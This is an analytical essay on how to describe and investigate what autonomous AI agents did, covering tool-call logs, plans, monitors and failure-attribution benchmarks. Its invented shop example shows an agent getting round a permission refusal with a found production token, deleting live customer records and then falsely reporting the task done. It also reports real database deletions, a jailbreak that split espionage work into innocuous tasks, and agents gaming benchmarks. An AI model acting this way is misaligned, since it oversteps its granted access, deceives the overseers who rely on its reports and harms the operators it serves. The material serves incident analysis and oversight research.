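# The Unit of Analysis for Describing What an Autonomous AI Agent Did

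## What an agent is made of and how its behavior can be described

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions to complete a task with little human input. The model is the trained network that produces text and chooses actions. The software, called the scaffold or harness, builds the model's inputs, runs its commands, returns the results and stores its memory. People use agents to write programs, compile research and buy things online. Agents occasionally delete the wrong files or send private data to a stranger, and someone then has to record what the agent did.

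An event of this kind can be described correctly in several ways. The loss of a database is the effect of a single command, but it is also a step in a plan, perhaps the pursuit of a goal, the output of a certain model in a certain scaffold, and the result of decisions people made before the agent started. The writer of an account must choose a unit of analysis, the thing its conclusions are about. An investigator who takes the command as the unit will probably recommend blocking that command, while one who looks at the earlier decisions may recommend moving the passwords.

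### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email, but it can write a request to do so. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the harness then executes the request and feeds the result back to the model as another message.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first builds the model's input, a list containing general instructions, tool definitions, a note on which files and networks the model can access, a note on the current folder, and finally the user's request. The scaffold sends this list to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or makes a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the request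 and its result to the list, and sends the longer list back to the model, which again either writes a message or makes a tool call. The model may make hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

The request is plain text in an agreed format. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model replies with the name of a weather function and the name of the city between two tags, and the scaffold extracts that string and runs the function. The same string would have no effect in a scaffold with no rule for it, so even the smallest "action of the agent" depends on both the model's text and the scaffold that carries it out.

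A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. The transcript records the run's inputs, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working out what to do, and it may not reflect everything that drives the model's choice. Codex keeps these as separate items. A call and its result share an identifier so that a reader can match them, and a reasoning item consists of a readable summary and an encrypted block. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces the list of items with a shorter one when a conversation passes a set length. From then on, the model works from a condensed version of its earlier steps, so an investigator who reads the full transcript sees more than the model had available for its later steps.

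### What the operator controls

The developer is the organization that trained the model. The operator is the person or organization that starts the agent and decides its permissions and environment. One company can be both. In Codex, the user's settings cover standing instructions, extra tools, the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach) and the approval mode, which determines when the agent must ask before running something. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides for running commands on the computer. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

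Many of the operator's decisions are not recorded in any settings file, such as which passwords are in the folder where the agent works, whether backups exist, and whether anyone reads the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. One problem it identifies is excessive tool access, which means the agent has more tools or wider privileges than its task needs. It also cites an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left it unusable.

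### Incident records, audits and evaluations

People keep incident records to find out why something went wrong and prevent it from happening again. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. This definition doesn't specify a unit of analysis, so an incident could be anything from a single command to a year of careless development.

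An audit checks whether an organization did what a law, a contract or its own policy required. Auditors therefore also examine periods when nothing went wrong, because a safeguard that nobody applied is a finding even if no harm followed.

An evaluation is a test, usually one that a company runs before giving users access to the system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates tests of what an agent can do from tests of whether it still does what it used to. Evaluators repeat each task because a model's outputs vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The guide also states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

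Even a pass or fail result can depend on how the agent's behavior is described. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged that it had found a better solution for the user.

### An invented example

In this invented case, an online shop uses an agent for routine maintenance, and an engineer asks it to clear old test data. The log of the run has six entries.

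| Entry | Time | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Instruction | Clear the test orders older than 90 days. |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | Tool call and result | Delete orders older than 90 days from the database shop-test, with the agent's own credentials. Result: permission denied. |
| 3 | 14:02:58 | Tool call and result | Search the project folder for the word "token". Result: the file deploy.env contains PROD_DB_TOKEN. |
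| 4 | 14:03:20 | Tool call and result | Delete orders older than 90 days, with the token from deploy.env. Result: 48,210 rows deleted from the database shop-live. |
| 5 | 14:03:41 | Tool call and result | Count orders older than 90 days, with the same token. Result: 0. |
| 6 | 14:03:55 | Final message | Done. I cleared the old test orders. |

The token, a string that works like a password, gave access to the production database, which the shop's customers use. The agent deleted the records of real purchases, and the test orders are still in place.

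The shop's investigators also learn three things missing from the log. The engineer had switched off the approval prompts a week earlier because they slowed the work. A colleague had left the production token in a file that the agent could read. The scaffold's standing instructions were for the model to finish tasks without stopping to ask questions.

At the level of the call, the scaffold ran a delete command at 14:03:20 with the token from deploy.env and removed 48,210 rows from shop-live. Entry 4 is enough to establish this, but it would look the same if the engineer had asked for the live orders to be deleted.

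A plan is the ordered steps by which an agent intends to finish a task. The agent may write the steps down, or a reader may have to infer them, as here. The test database denied the agent access, so the agent looked for another credential, repeated the deletion with it, and checked the count. This description draws on entries 2 to 5 together and includes a fact that is missing from the call, that the deletion followed a refusal. Codex has a built-in tool that lets the model update a task plan, and in a scaffold like that the plan might have had its own log entries.

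The agent's goal, meaning the outcome a reader takes its actions to aim at, is harder to identify and may differ from the task. All six entries fit two explanations. The agent may have been trying to clear the test orders and mistaken one database for the other, in which case its final message is an honest mistake. Or it may have been trying to reach a state it could report as finished, regardless of which orders it had to delete, in which case the message is closer to a lie.

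One can also describe the model together with its scaffold. A model instructed not to stop and ask deleted live data while running in a scaffold that returned the refusal to it like any other result and ran its next command unchecked. This description lets us compare scaffolds, since the same model might have done no damage in one that paused the run at the first refusal.

The six entries also omit two decisions by the operator. The shop left a production token where its agent could read it and switched off the approval prompts, and it lost 48,210 customer records.

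### Several true descriptions of one event

Philosophers of action have studied this puzzle in human beings. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who pumps water into a house's cistern, knowing that someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Anscombe held that this is one action under four descriptions, ordered so that each gives an intention behind the action as the previous one describes it. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, took the same view of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Joel Feinberg coined the term "accordion effect" in 1965 for how easily an account of an action can stretch to include its effects or shrink to the movement of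 a finger. Davidson added that only the description stretches, while the action stays the same. Alvin Goldman held instead that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two distinct actions, as the University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* notes. On either view, the person flipped the switch and turned on the light. Since both descriptions are true, the choice of which to use in a report has to depend on what the report is for.

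We can describe one event in many ways without assuming any intentions, so this applies to a model even if it has none in the sense that Anscombe and Davidson had in mind. Davidson's own example is an injury, which we can redescribe by its cause and call a burn. "The command removed 48,210 rows" and "the shop lost its customers' records" are related in the same way. Davidson does limit the accordion effect to agents who intend something under some description. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, not that the bat did. "The agent destroyed the records to make the task look finished" assumes much more than the first two descriptions, because it attributes a purpose to the agent.

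Equally true descriptions of an act can also differ in whether the agent knows them. A passage reprinted in University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* describes a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is one of Smith's planks, although both descriptions are of the same act. The invented agent deleted old orders, and in doing so it deleted customers' orders. To judge whether the second description was available to the agent, we can check the log, which shows that the name PROD_DB_TOKEN was in the model's input after entry 3 and the name shop-live after entry 4, both before the final message about "test orders". Neither the log nor asking the agent afterwards would settle whether either name influenced what the model wrote next. Anscombe raised the same difficulty about the man at the pump, who might protest that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his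 job, because she doubted that a man could fix his intentions just by announcing them.

### What the log stores and what the report concludes

The unit of recording is the smallest thing that a log stores as a separate entry. In the invented log, it is a message, or a call with its result. Codex stores the call and the result as two items. The unit of analysis doesn't have to match the unit of recording. Investigators can draw conclusions about goals from a log of calls, provided that they explain how the calls support those conclusions and say which entries they rely on.

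Writers make mistakes when they confuse the two. Suppose the shop's report opens with "The agent set out to get around access controls." A reader may think the log recorded this, but it is an interpretation of entries 2, 3 and 4 that a colleague could reasonably dispute. Investigators can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Because the log consists of calls, they treat the calls as all there was to find and never mention the approval prompts, which the engineer switched off a week before the run began.

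A fine-grained record can support conclusions about the run as a whole, but no one can recover the details from a coarse record. Anyone can reconstruct the run from the six entries. If the shop had kept only entry 6, it would have had a record of a successful cleanup. Anthropic guards against this in evaluations by separating the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside the model. If an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

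A log of a single run, however detailed, cannot support some conclusions about an agent's behavior. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, point out that the same pattern of behavior may come from the model's foundations, such as its architecture and what it has learned, or from its surroundings, meaning the roles, objectives and rules it is given. They propose changing the surroundings to tell which. A pattern that persists under different prompts and constraints probably comes from the foundations, and one that shifts probably comes from the surroundings. This is a rule of thumb, and a pattern may have both sources. For the shop, the test would mean restoring the database, putting a harmless copy in its place, and running the task many times, with and without the instruction not to stop and ask. The log of the original run proves that the orders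 are gone, but it would take repeated runs to show how often this model, in this scaffold, would search for a token after a refusal.

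## Describing each tool call

There is little doubt from the log of the shop's run that the deletion at 14:03:20 happened, even though the log doesn't show why the agent looked for a second credential. This is the main reason to take the tool call as the unit of analysis. A call happens at a definite time, under an account with definite permissions, and returns a result. Two investigators who disagree about whether the model was careless or deceptive will still record the same call. They can also see what may be the most useful fact in the log, that the failed deletion used the agent's own credentials and the successful one used a different token.

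Software can also check a call against a rule. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent from outside by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. The operator can write down a prohibition, such as never reading a private key, before the run starts. A single system call proves a breach, so the monitor can raise an alert at once. Failure to meet an obligation, such as following the developers' guidance, can't be established until the run is over. Using general rules that each test one system call, the monitor caught four of the five kinds of attack that the researchers tried and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The test was small, and a system call is smaller than a tool call, but the result shows that checking single events can work without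 interpreting the agent's text. The usual alternative is to have a second model judge the transcript, but that model may miss details, give different answers on different readings, or be misled by hostile text in a tool's output.

Sometimes a single tool call causes all the damage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports one such case. Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, said that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with one call to the company's cloud provider. An account of that call covers the whole loss and raises a question the company can act on, which is how one call could reach both the data and the backups.

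### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how much an investigator can learn from this kind of evidence. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser and send email. The researchers installed it on a virtual machine, performed known actions, copied the disk after each one, and compared consecutive copies to see which files had changed. They also read the source code and checked the recovered files against what they had typed.

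Most of the evidence is in one hidden folder. It holds the current settings and backups of earlier ones, account credentials, the files that define the assistant's persona, its daily memory notes, files that users have sent it, and the schedule and history of its automatic jobs. The session transcripts are the richest source. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it. OpenClaw stores its running logs elsewhere and deletes those older than 24 hours.

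The transcript links each tool call to its result by a shared identifier, as Codex does, and marks the result with the time and any error. The running logs use the same identifier, so a call that appears there but not in the transcript may mean that someone tampered with the transcript. The investigator uses these entries to build what Gruber and Hilgert describe as a factual record of what the agent did and when, without yet trying to explain why.

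To link a call to a request, the investigator reads back from the call to the model's message containing it, which may also include visible reasoning, and then to the user's request. The investigator checks whether the reasoning refers to the request, a note in memory, a scheduled job, or something the model worked out earlier. OpenClaw can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and the main agent's instructions appear in a subagent's transcript under the role "user". A call can therefore look like a person requested it when no one did, and the investigator needs the main agent's records to correct the mistake.

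Gruber and Hilgert then grade each action's autonomy by whether the user instructed it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent initiated it, with a fourth grade for cases the evidence does not settle. In the shop's log, the agent tried to delete old orders from shop-test on the user's direct instruction. The search for the word "token" is harder to grade. Nobody asked for it, but one could argue that it followed from the instruction because the agent needed access to finish the task. Two careful investigators could agree on the exact text of the log entry and still grade the search differently.

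Gruber and Hilgert accordingly call attribution an "interpretive" activity. It recovers no new artifacts and consists of reasoning about how the existing ones are related. They give three reasons why the result stays uncertain:

- The visible reasoning is only a partial view, and several providers return a summary in place of the full text.
- OpenClaw does not store the exact input that the model received at each step, and the memory and settings files that went into it may have changed since.
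- The same request can leave different traces. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of recurring tasks, even when the researchers held constant everything they could control.

The study covers one version of one assistant on one operating system, and other agents may keep more or fewer records. In an earlier study that Gruber and Hilgert compare with their own, AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, left no structured record of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert say the central question in such a case is what the agent did compared with what the user requested, knew or intended. In their results, recorded tool calls are firm evidence of what the agent did but don't establish what the user requested, knew or intended, and this probably holds for other agents too.

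### Tool data across a population

Researchers can count the tools that people install for thousands of agents, even though they can't add up those agents' goals. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers that each offer an agent one or more tools. Stein collected 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts who labeled samples of the tools agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

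Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, including tools for cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse. Financial regulators would like to know about such growth early, and the institute built the monitor as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. Incident reports could not have shown the trend, because most of these tools have never been part of an incident.

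The figures describe tools, though, and measure calls only indirectly. A download means someone installed a server, but doesn't show that an agent ever used it. Stein's method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Download data were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and they omit the ready-made connections that chatbot companies offer. Stein suggests the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

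A bigger limitation is that some tools have many uses. By the end of the period, general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, made up half of downloads. A regulator can tell from the name of a cryptocurrency transfer tool most of what a call to it will do, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. Stein concludes that this method cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, and that it will become less informative if their share keeps growing. Since 94% of the general-purpose downloads involved tools that can act, the method is least informative where the potential for harm is greatest.

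### One call can contain many acts

The same problem affects the log of a single run, because a call has no fixed size. The designer of a scaffold decides which tools to offer. If the scaffold has separate tools for listing, reading and deleting files, a cleanup may take hundreds of calls. If it has only a shell, the model can write the whole cleanup as one command with a loop, and the log will contain one entry.

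Bühler and colleagues measured a case of this by asking a coding agent to find the made-up references in a bibliography. The agent wrote a short program to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications. The transcript shows a single action, while the system-level record shows 35 connections to Crossref. The researchers also constructed a more worrying example, in which someone has tampered with the instructions that come with a task. The transcript shows one successful call, but in that call the agent runs a script that sends the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check that the user expected.

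A count of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent did, and rates per call are hard to compare. An agent that makes one forbidden call in a thousand will seem to get worse if its developers merge several tools into one, even though it does the same things as before.

One remedy is to record events smaller than a tool call. System-level monitoring covers every program the agent starts and doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. But there is no natural limit to how small the recorded events should be, and someone still has to judge which ones matter, which the smaller unit was supposed to make unnecessary. Bühler and colleagues, for example, sensibly leave out frequent system calls that name no file, program or host, such as those that manage memory or get the time.

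Smaller events take more work to connect to what a person asked for. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of a request to find and fix a bug in a login module. At the operating system level, this becomes a long series of file reads, compilations and test runs, and someone has to decide whether the series is a legitimate way to carry out the request. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that records of tool calls and records of system events don't match up by themselves. An entry for a shell command doesn't prove that the command ran, and a record of a program connecting to a server doesn't show which agent wanted the connection. Matching the records by time fails when several agents work at once.

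Wong and Chen's system links a command to a program only if exactly one program on record fits, and it labels the link as an inference. Their tests still produced false matches, because a wrong program could look like the only candidate when the monitor had missed the right one. They argue that when assigning accountability, a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted unknown, since investigators may blame one agent for what another did. So an investigator who moves from tool calls to system calls gets a more complete record but has to infer more about who caused each event.

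### The same command in two places

In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command that emptied the user table. The command would have been harmless on a test database, but the address the project listed for its test database was the live database's address.

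AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a second case, about two weeks later, in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of a developer's database with a tool called Prisma. The agent used a command that compares two versions of a database and needs a disposable copy, called a shadow database, to work in. The command received the live database's address instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains on Prisma's blog that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because a shadow database is meant to be wiped. Fortune (2026) reported a similar loss by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. After a setup mistake on a new laptop, his coding agent erased a live system when it should have removed duplicates.

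A rule that bans these commands would stop ordinary testing, and one that allows them would have permitted all three losses. Describing each call would work better if the log also recorded which database the command reached, something as observable as the time. In the shop's log, the name shop-live does appear in the result of the deletion. But this wouldn't have been enough for Lemos, because his project's settings called the live database a test database. A log that copied that label would have recorded a routine cleanup of a test database.

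Madden's conclusion favors the call as the unit of analysis. He sees these as failures of the tool more than of the agent, and his solution is to make the destructive call impossible. Prisma's new version has no reset command and no shadow database, and it can reject any command that deletes rows without stating a condition. Measures like these work regardless of what the agent is trying to do. Madden is promoting his company's product, but he admits that no tool can stop a program that holds the keys to a production database from connecting to it directly. The check for a missing condition wouldn't have helped the shop either, since its agent did state a condition, deleting only orders older than 90 days.

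The same command, run in the same place, can be innocent or harmful depending on the request behind it. *AgentLoupe* (2026) gives the example of an agent writing to the file that schedules jobs on a Linux computer. An administrator may have asked for a nightly backup, or an attacker may have planted an instruction in something the agent read. The request also matters in the results of Bühler and colleagues, who ran an agent three times on each of 77 tasks and examined the tasks on which all three runs had passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading. The system calls showed the agent's actions, but identifying the unrelated ones also required knowing the task.

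### Harmful work in ordinary-looking calls

Someone who wants to misuse an agent can exploit this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's software split the operation into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

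Security firms do carry out such tests, and the group mostly used the standard tools for them. A call made during the campaign could look just like one made during a test that the target had paid for. The two would differ in who ordered the work and whether the target agreed to it, but a call doesn't include that information. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the pattern across many requests exposed the group.

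Anthropic's report gives phases and totals instead of individual calls, so outsiders can't judge how ordinary each call looked. The tasks it mentions are larger than single calls, but splitting them further probably wouldn't make the pieces look more suspicious.

To some extent, incident records already treat an event as one unit, however many tool calls it involved. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists one entry for the PocketOS deletion, which took a single call, and one for GTG-1002, which sent thousands of requests at its peak. The database files both by the event, the organizations that developed and deployed the system, and those it harmed.

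### Storing calls with their context

The best reply to all these objections is to keep recording calls and store more with each one. The entry for a call could include the user's request, the account and its permissions, the system the command reached, the programs it started, and links to earlier entries. An investigator could then see that a cleanup command had reached a live database, or that a deletion came after a refusal. None of the objections is a reason to stop recording calls, and a log without calls would be much worse.

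But this reply makes the call the unit of recording and makes it harder to defend as the unit of analysis, because a conclusion that the agent got around a refusal is still about several entries. The reply also weakens the claim that a description of calls needs no theory. A scaffold can't store everything, so its designer has to guess which facts will matter later. Few designers would think to record alongside a delete command that an engineer had switched off the approval prompts a week earlier. Some of the context will also be inferred, like the links between commands and programs in Wong and Chen's system, so the log has to distinguish observations from inferences.

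The call is still an important unit of analysis for checking prohibitions that apply whatever the purpose. An auditor can tell from single events whether any agent read a private key last month. In the shop, a rule against using PROD_DB_TOKEN would have caught the deletion at 14:03:20, whether the model had confused two databases or was trying to make an unfinished task look finished. The choice of rule matters, because a rule against deleting orders would also have caught the first attempt, which the engineer had asked for. Neither rule would have caught the search for "token" at 14:02:58. Programmers run such searches all the time, and this one looks suspicious only to a reader who knows that the database had just refused the agent access.

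## Describing the plan and the whole run

A reader has to compare entries to judge the search for "token". The same is true when an agent repeats a failing command, skips a required check or reports success too early. This is the main argument for describing the whole run, or the plan that connects its calls.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. Human annotators found four faults in the run: malformed tool calls, searches that turned up nothing relevant, a failure to adapt after repeated errors, and the invented figures. A check of each step on its own caught only the malformed calls and the invented figures. A check of the run as a whole caught every fault except the malformed calls.

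### Three things called a plan

People use "the plan" to mean three things, which can differ. A written plan is a list of steps that the agent produces, such as the task list in Codex. A followed plan is the order of work that the agent's calls show. An inferred plan is an analyst's account of how the calls fit together, including why one led to the next.

Suppose the shop's scaffold had a planning tool, and the model had used it after entry 1 to write three items: delete the old orders from shop-test, count what is left, and report to the engineer. The plan it followed had an extra step, the search for a credential, and the deletion reached shop-live instead of shop-test. The model could still have marked every item done, because a deletion did succeed, the count did return 0, and the engineer did get a report. An auditor who read only the written plan would find nothing wrong. A log that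 kept the plan's versions beside the calls would make the mismatch easier to see. The plan an analyst infers would depend on whether they think the agent confused the two databases or wanted any credential that worked.

The written plan is still useful evidence, because plans affect what agents do. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan in its instructions. The standard plan helped the agent fix more software issues, while a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The agent also departed from its plans, but periodic reminders reduced this. When the instructions contained no plan, the models fell back on workflows they had learned in training, so an agent can follow a plan that nobody wrote down. The researchers supplied the plans in this study, and an agent may treat its own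 plan differently.

### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Many evaluations reduce the run to a single score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores measure an agent's abilities inaccurately, predict its usefulness poorly, and hide dangerous actions.

Scores can misstate ability in either direction. Some web-browsing agents found a benchmark's answers online and copied them, and some coding agents found a later version of the code, with the bug fixed, in the project's history. In the other direction, a scoring bug led the evaluator METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark, and overly strict margins for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5 on another.

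Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of usefulness. METR found that software maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, often because of poor code quality. Time limits also distort results, since a slightly faster agent may finish many more tasks without being more skilled.

Customer-service agents have made dangerous errors, such as refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount. In its visible reasoning, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test, but then answered honestly and got the same score as if it had never considered underperforming. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error also gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project.

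Examples like these can't show how common the problems are, so Kirgis and colleagues also examined one benchmark in full. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent has to serve a simulated customer while following the airline's written policy. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the answer key contradicted the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. Once they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. Their automated screening considered only failed runs, so it could not find runs that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

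They then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut may not work. They are answering the objection that only success matters and evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent achieves it. Anthropic also recommends grading a coding agent's transcript along with its result, but warns that fixed checks, such as a list of required tool calls, can fail an agent that found an unexpected but valid solution.

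Another objection is that someone has to read all these logs, and if the reader is a model, its judgments need checking too. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks in τ-Bench Airline as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, while people confirmed 25. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a specific behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This seems right for a question like whether the agent deleted a database. It's less convincing when the question is where a failed run went wrong, which is what investigators usually ask.

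### Failure attribution

Failure attribution is the task of finding the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) established the task with Who&When, a benchmark built from the failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems.

Their definition rests on an imagined correction. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, replace the mistaken action at t with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust. If Z changes from 1 to 0, the mistake at t is a decisive error. A run may contain several decisive errors, and Who&When takes the earliest:

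t* = min { t : Z(run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0 }

Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs of 184 failures and applying this definition to them. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these cases by discussion. The best automated method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. A model that read the whole log at once was better at naming the agent, while one that read it step by step was usually better at finding the step. Most of these results come from GPT-4o and are now out of date, but later work has kept the benchmark's definition and many of its labels.

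### How AgentRx works

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for a slightly different step, the first failure from which the agents do not recover. They call it the critical failure. Their system, developed at Microsoft, works in four stages:

1. It converts logs from different agents into one common format.
2. It writes constraints, which are conditions that the run ought to satisfy. Some come from the descriptions of the tools and from the operator's policy, if there is one, and apply to the whole run. Others come from the task and the steps so far.
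3. It checks the run step by step. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies at a given step, and an assertion, which the step then satisfies or violates. Code handles exact comparisons, and a model handles checks that require reading. Each violation goes into a validation log with the evidence for it.
4. A model reads the run, the validation log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It then names the critical step and assigns it one of nine categories of failure.

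In one run, an agent reported that a shop had 11 T-shirt options available. AgentRx generated a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match the agent's. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives "Do not delete data without user confirmation" as an example of a policy AgentRx can turn into a constraint. In the invented shop, a rule like that might flag both deletions. A constraint based on the engineer's request, limiting deletions to test data, would flag only entry 4, where the result names shop-live.

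Two of the nine categories concern plans. The judge should choose plan adherence failure if the plan was right but the agent departed from it, including by taking unplanned extra steps. The judge should choose intent–plan misalignment if the agent misunderstood the user and planned the wrong thing. The shop's case could fit either category. The search for a token is an unplanned extra step if the agent's actions are compared with the imagined written plan. But an analyst who infers that the agent planned to delete old orders wherever a credential allowed it would say that the plan itself was wrong.

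Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs, which took people 62.5 hours to label. Three annotators labeled 30 of the runs independently, with an average agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The runs came from τ-bench (retail customer service), Flash (troubleshooting of cloud services), Magentic-One (web and file tasks) and RelWork, a mixture from two earlier collections. The last two columns show how often GPT-5, as a judge, found the exact critical step without AgentRx's additions and then with them.

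| Runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| RelWork | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The figures for Flash are high largely because its runs are short, so a judge has only about three steps to choose from. The AgentRx column also gives the best of several versions for each set, and on Flash the best version used the checklist without the validation log. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, measured against an adapted Who&When method. Compared with a plain GPT-5 judge, the gain is 2 to 13 percentage points. On the long τ-bench and Magentic-One runs, AgentRx misses the exact step more often than it finds it.

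AgentRx can also label a symptom as the cause. In one run, the directing agent wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that belief. AgentRx identified the cause as a much later step, where a safety filter blocked the run.

### One judge or many small judgments

Madvil and colleagues tested more directly whether dividing up the reading helps. In their method, GPT-5.4 evaluates each model output and tool call separately and gives reasons. By default, a failure at any step counts as a failure of the larger unit that contains it. Other scores, such as how closely the agent kept to its stated plan, apply to the whole run. They compared this method with a single GPT-5.4 judge that read the full transcript in one pass, using TRAIL, a collection of 148 runs in which people had marked 841 errors.

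On general research questions from the GAIA benchmark, 82.3% of the steps that the structured method flagged matched a marked error, compared with 29.2% for the single judge. On the longer SWE-bench runs, the figures were 86.0% and 7.0%. The single judge also couldn't process about 23% of the SWE-bench transcripts because they were too long. The judge was much better at recognizing which kinds of error a run contained than at locating them, which fits the Who&When result that reading a run step by step helps to find the step where the error occurred.

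Since both methods used the same model, the difference must come mostly from how each used it. But the measure counts only the steps a method flags, so it doesn't show how many errors the method missed. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a vendor in this field. Their scores aren't comparable with AgentRx's, because TRAIL marks every error in a run and AgentRx looks for one.

The labels also have problems. In one TRAIL run, the agent made the same malformed call repeatedly. The annotators assigned the error to the tool at steps 4 and 5, and to the model's output at steps 6 and 7. In another run, the agent skipped a search that its plan called for and made up an answer. The annotators recorded this one act under two categories, deviation from the task and failure to follow instructions.

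### Whether there is a single decisive step

Who&When and AgentRx measure accuracy as agreement with a label that names one step. This makes sense only if a failed run has one such step.

Often more than one correction would have been enough. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this by rerunning failures in a simulated back office of an online retailer. They restored the state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one that a diagnosing model proposed, and let the agent continue five times. From the resulting success rate, they subtracted the rate after replaying the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway.

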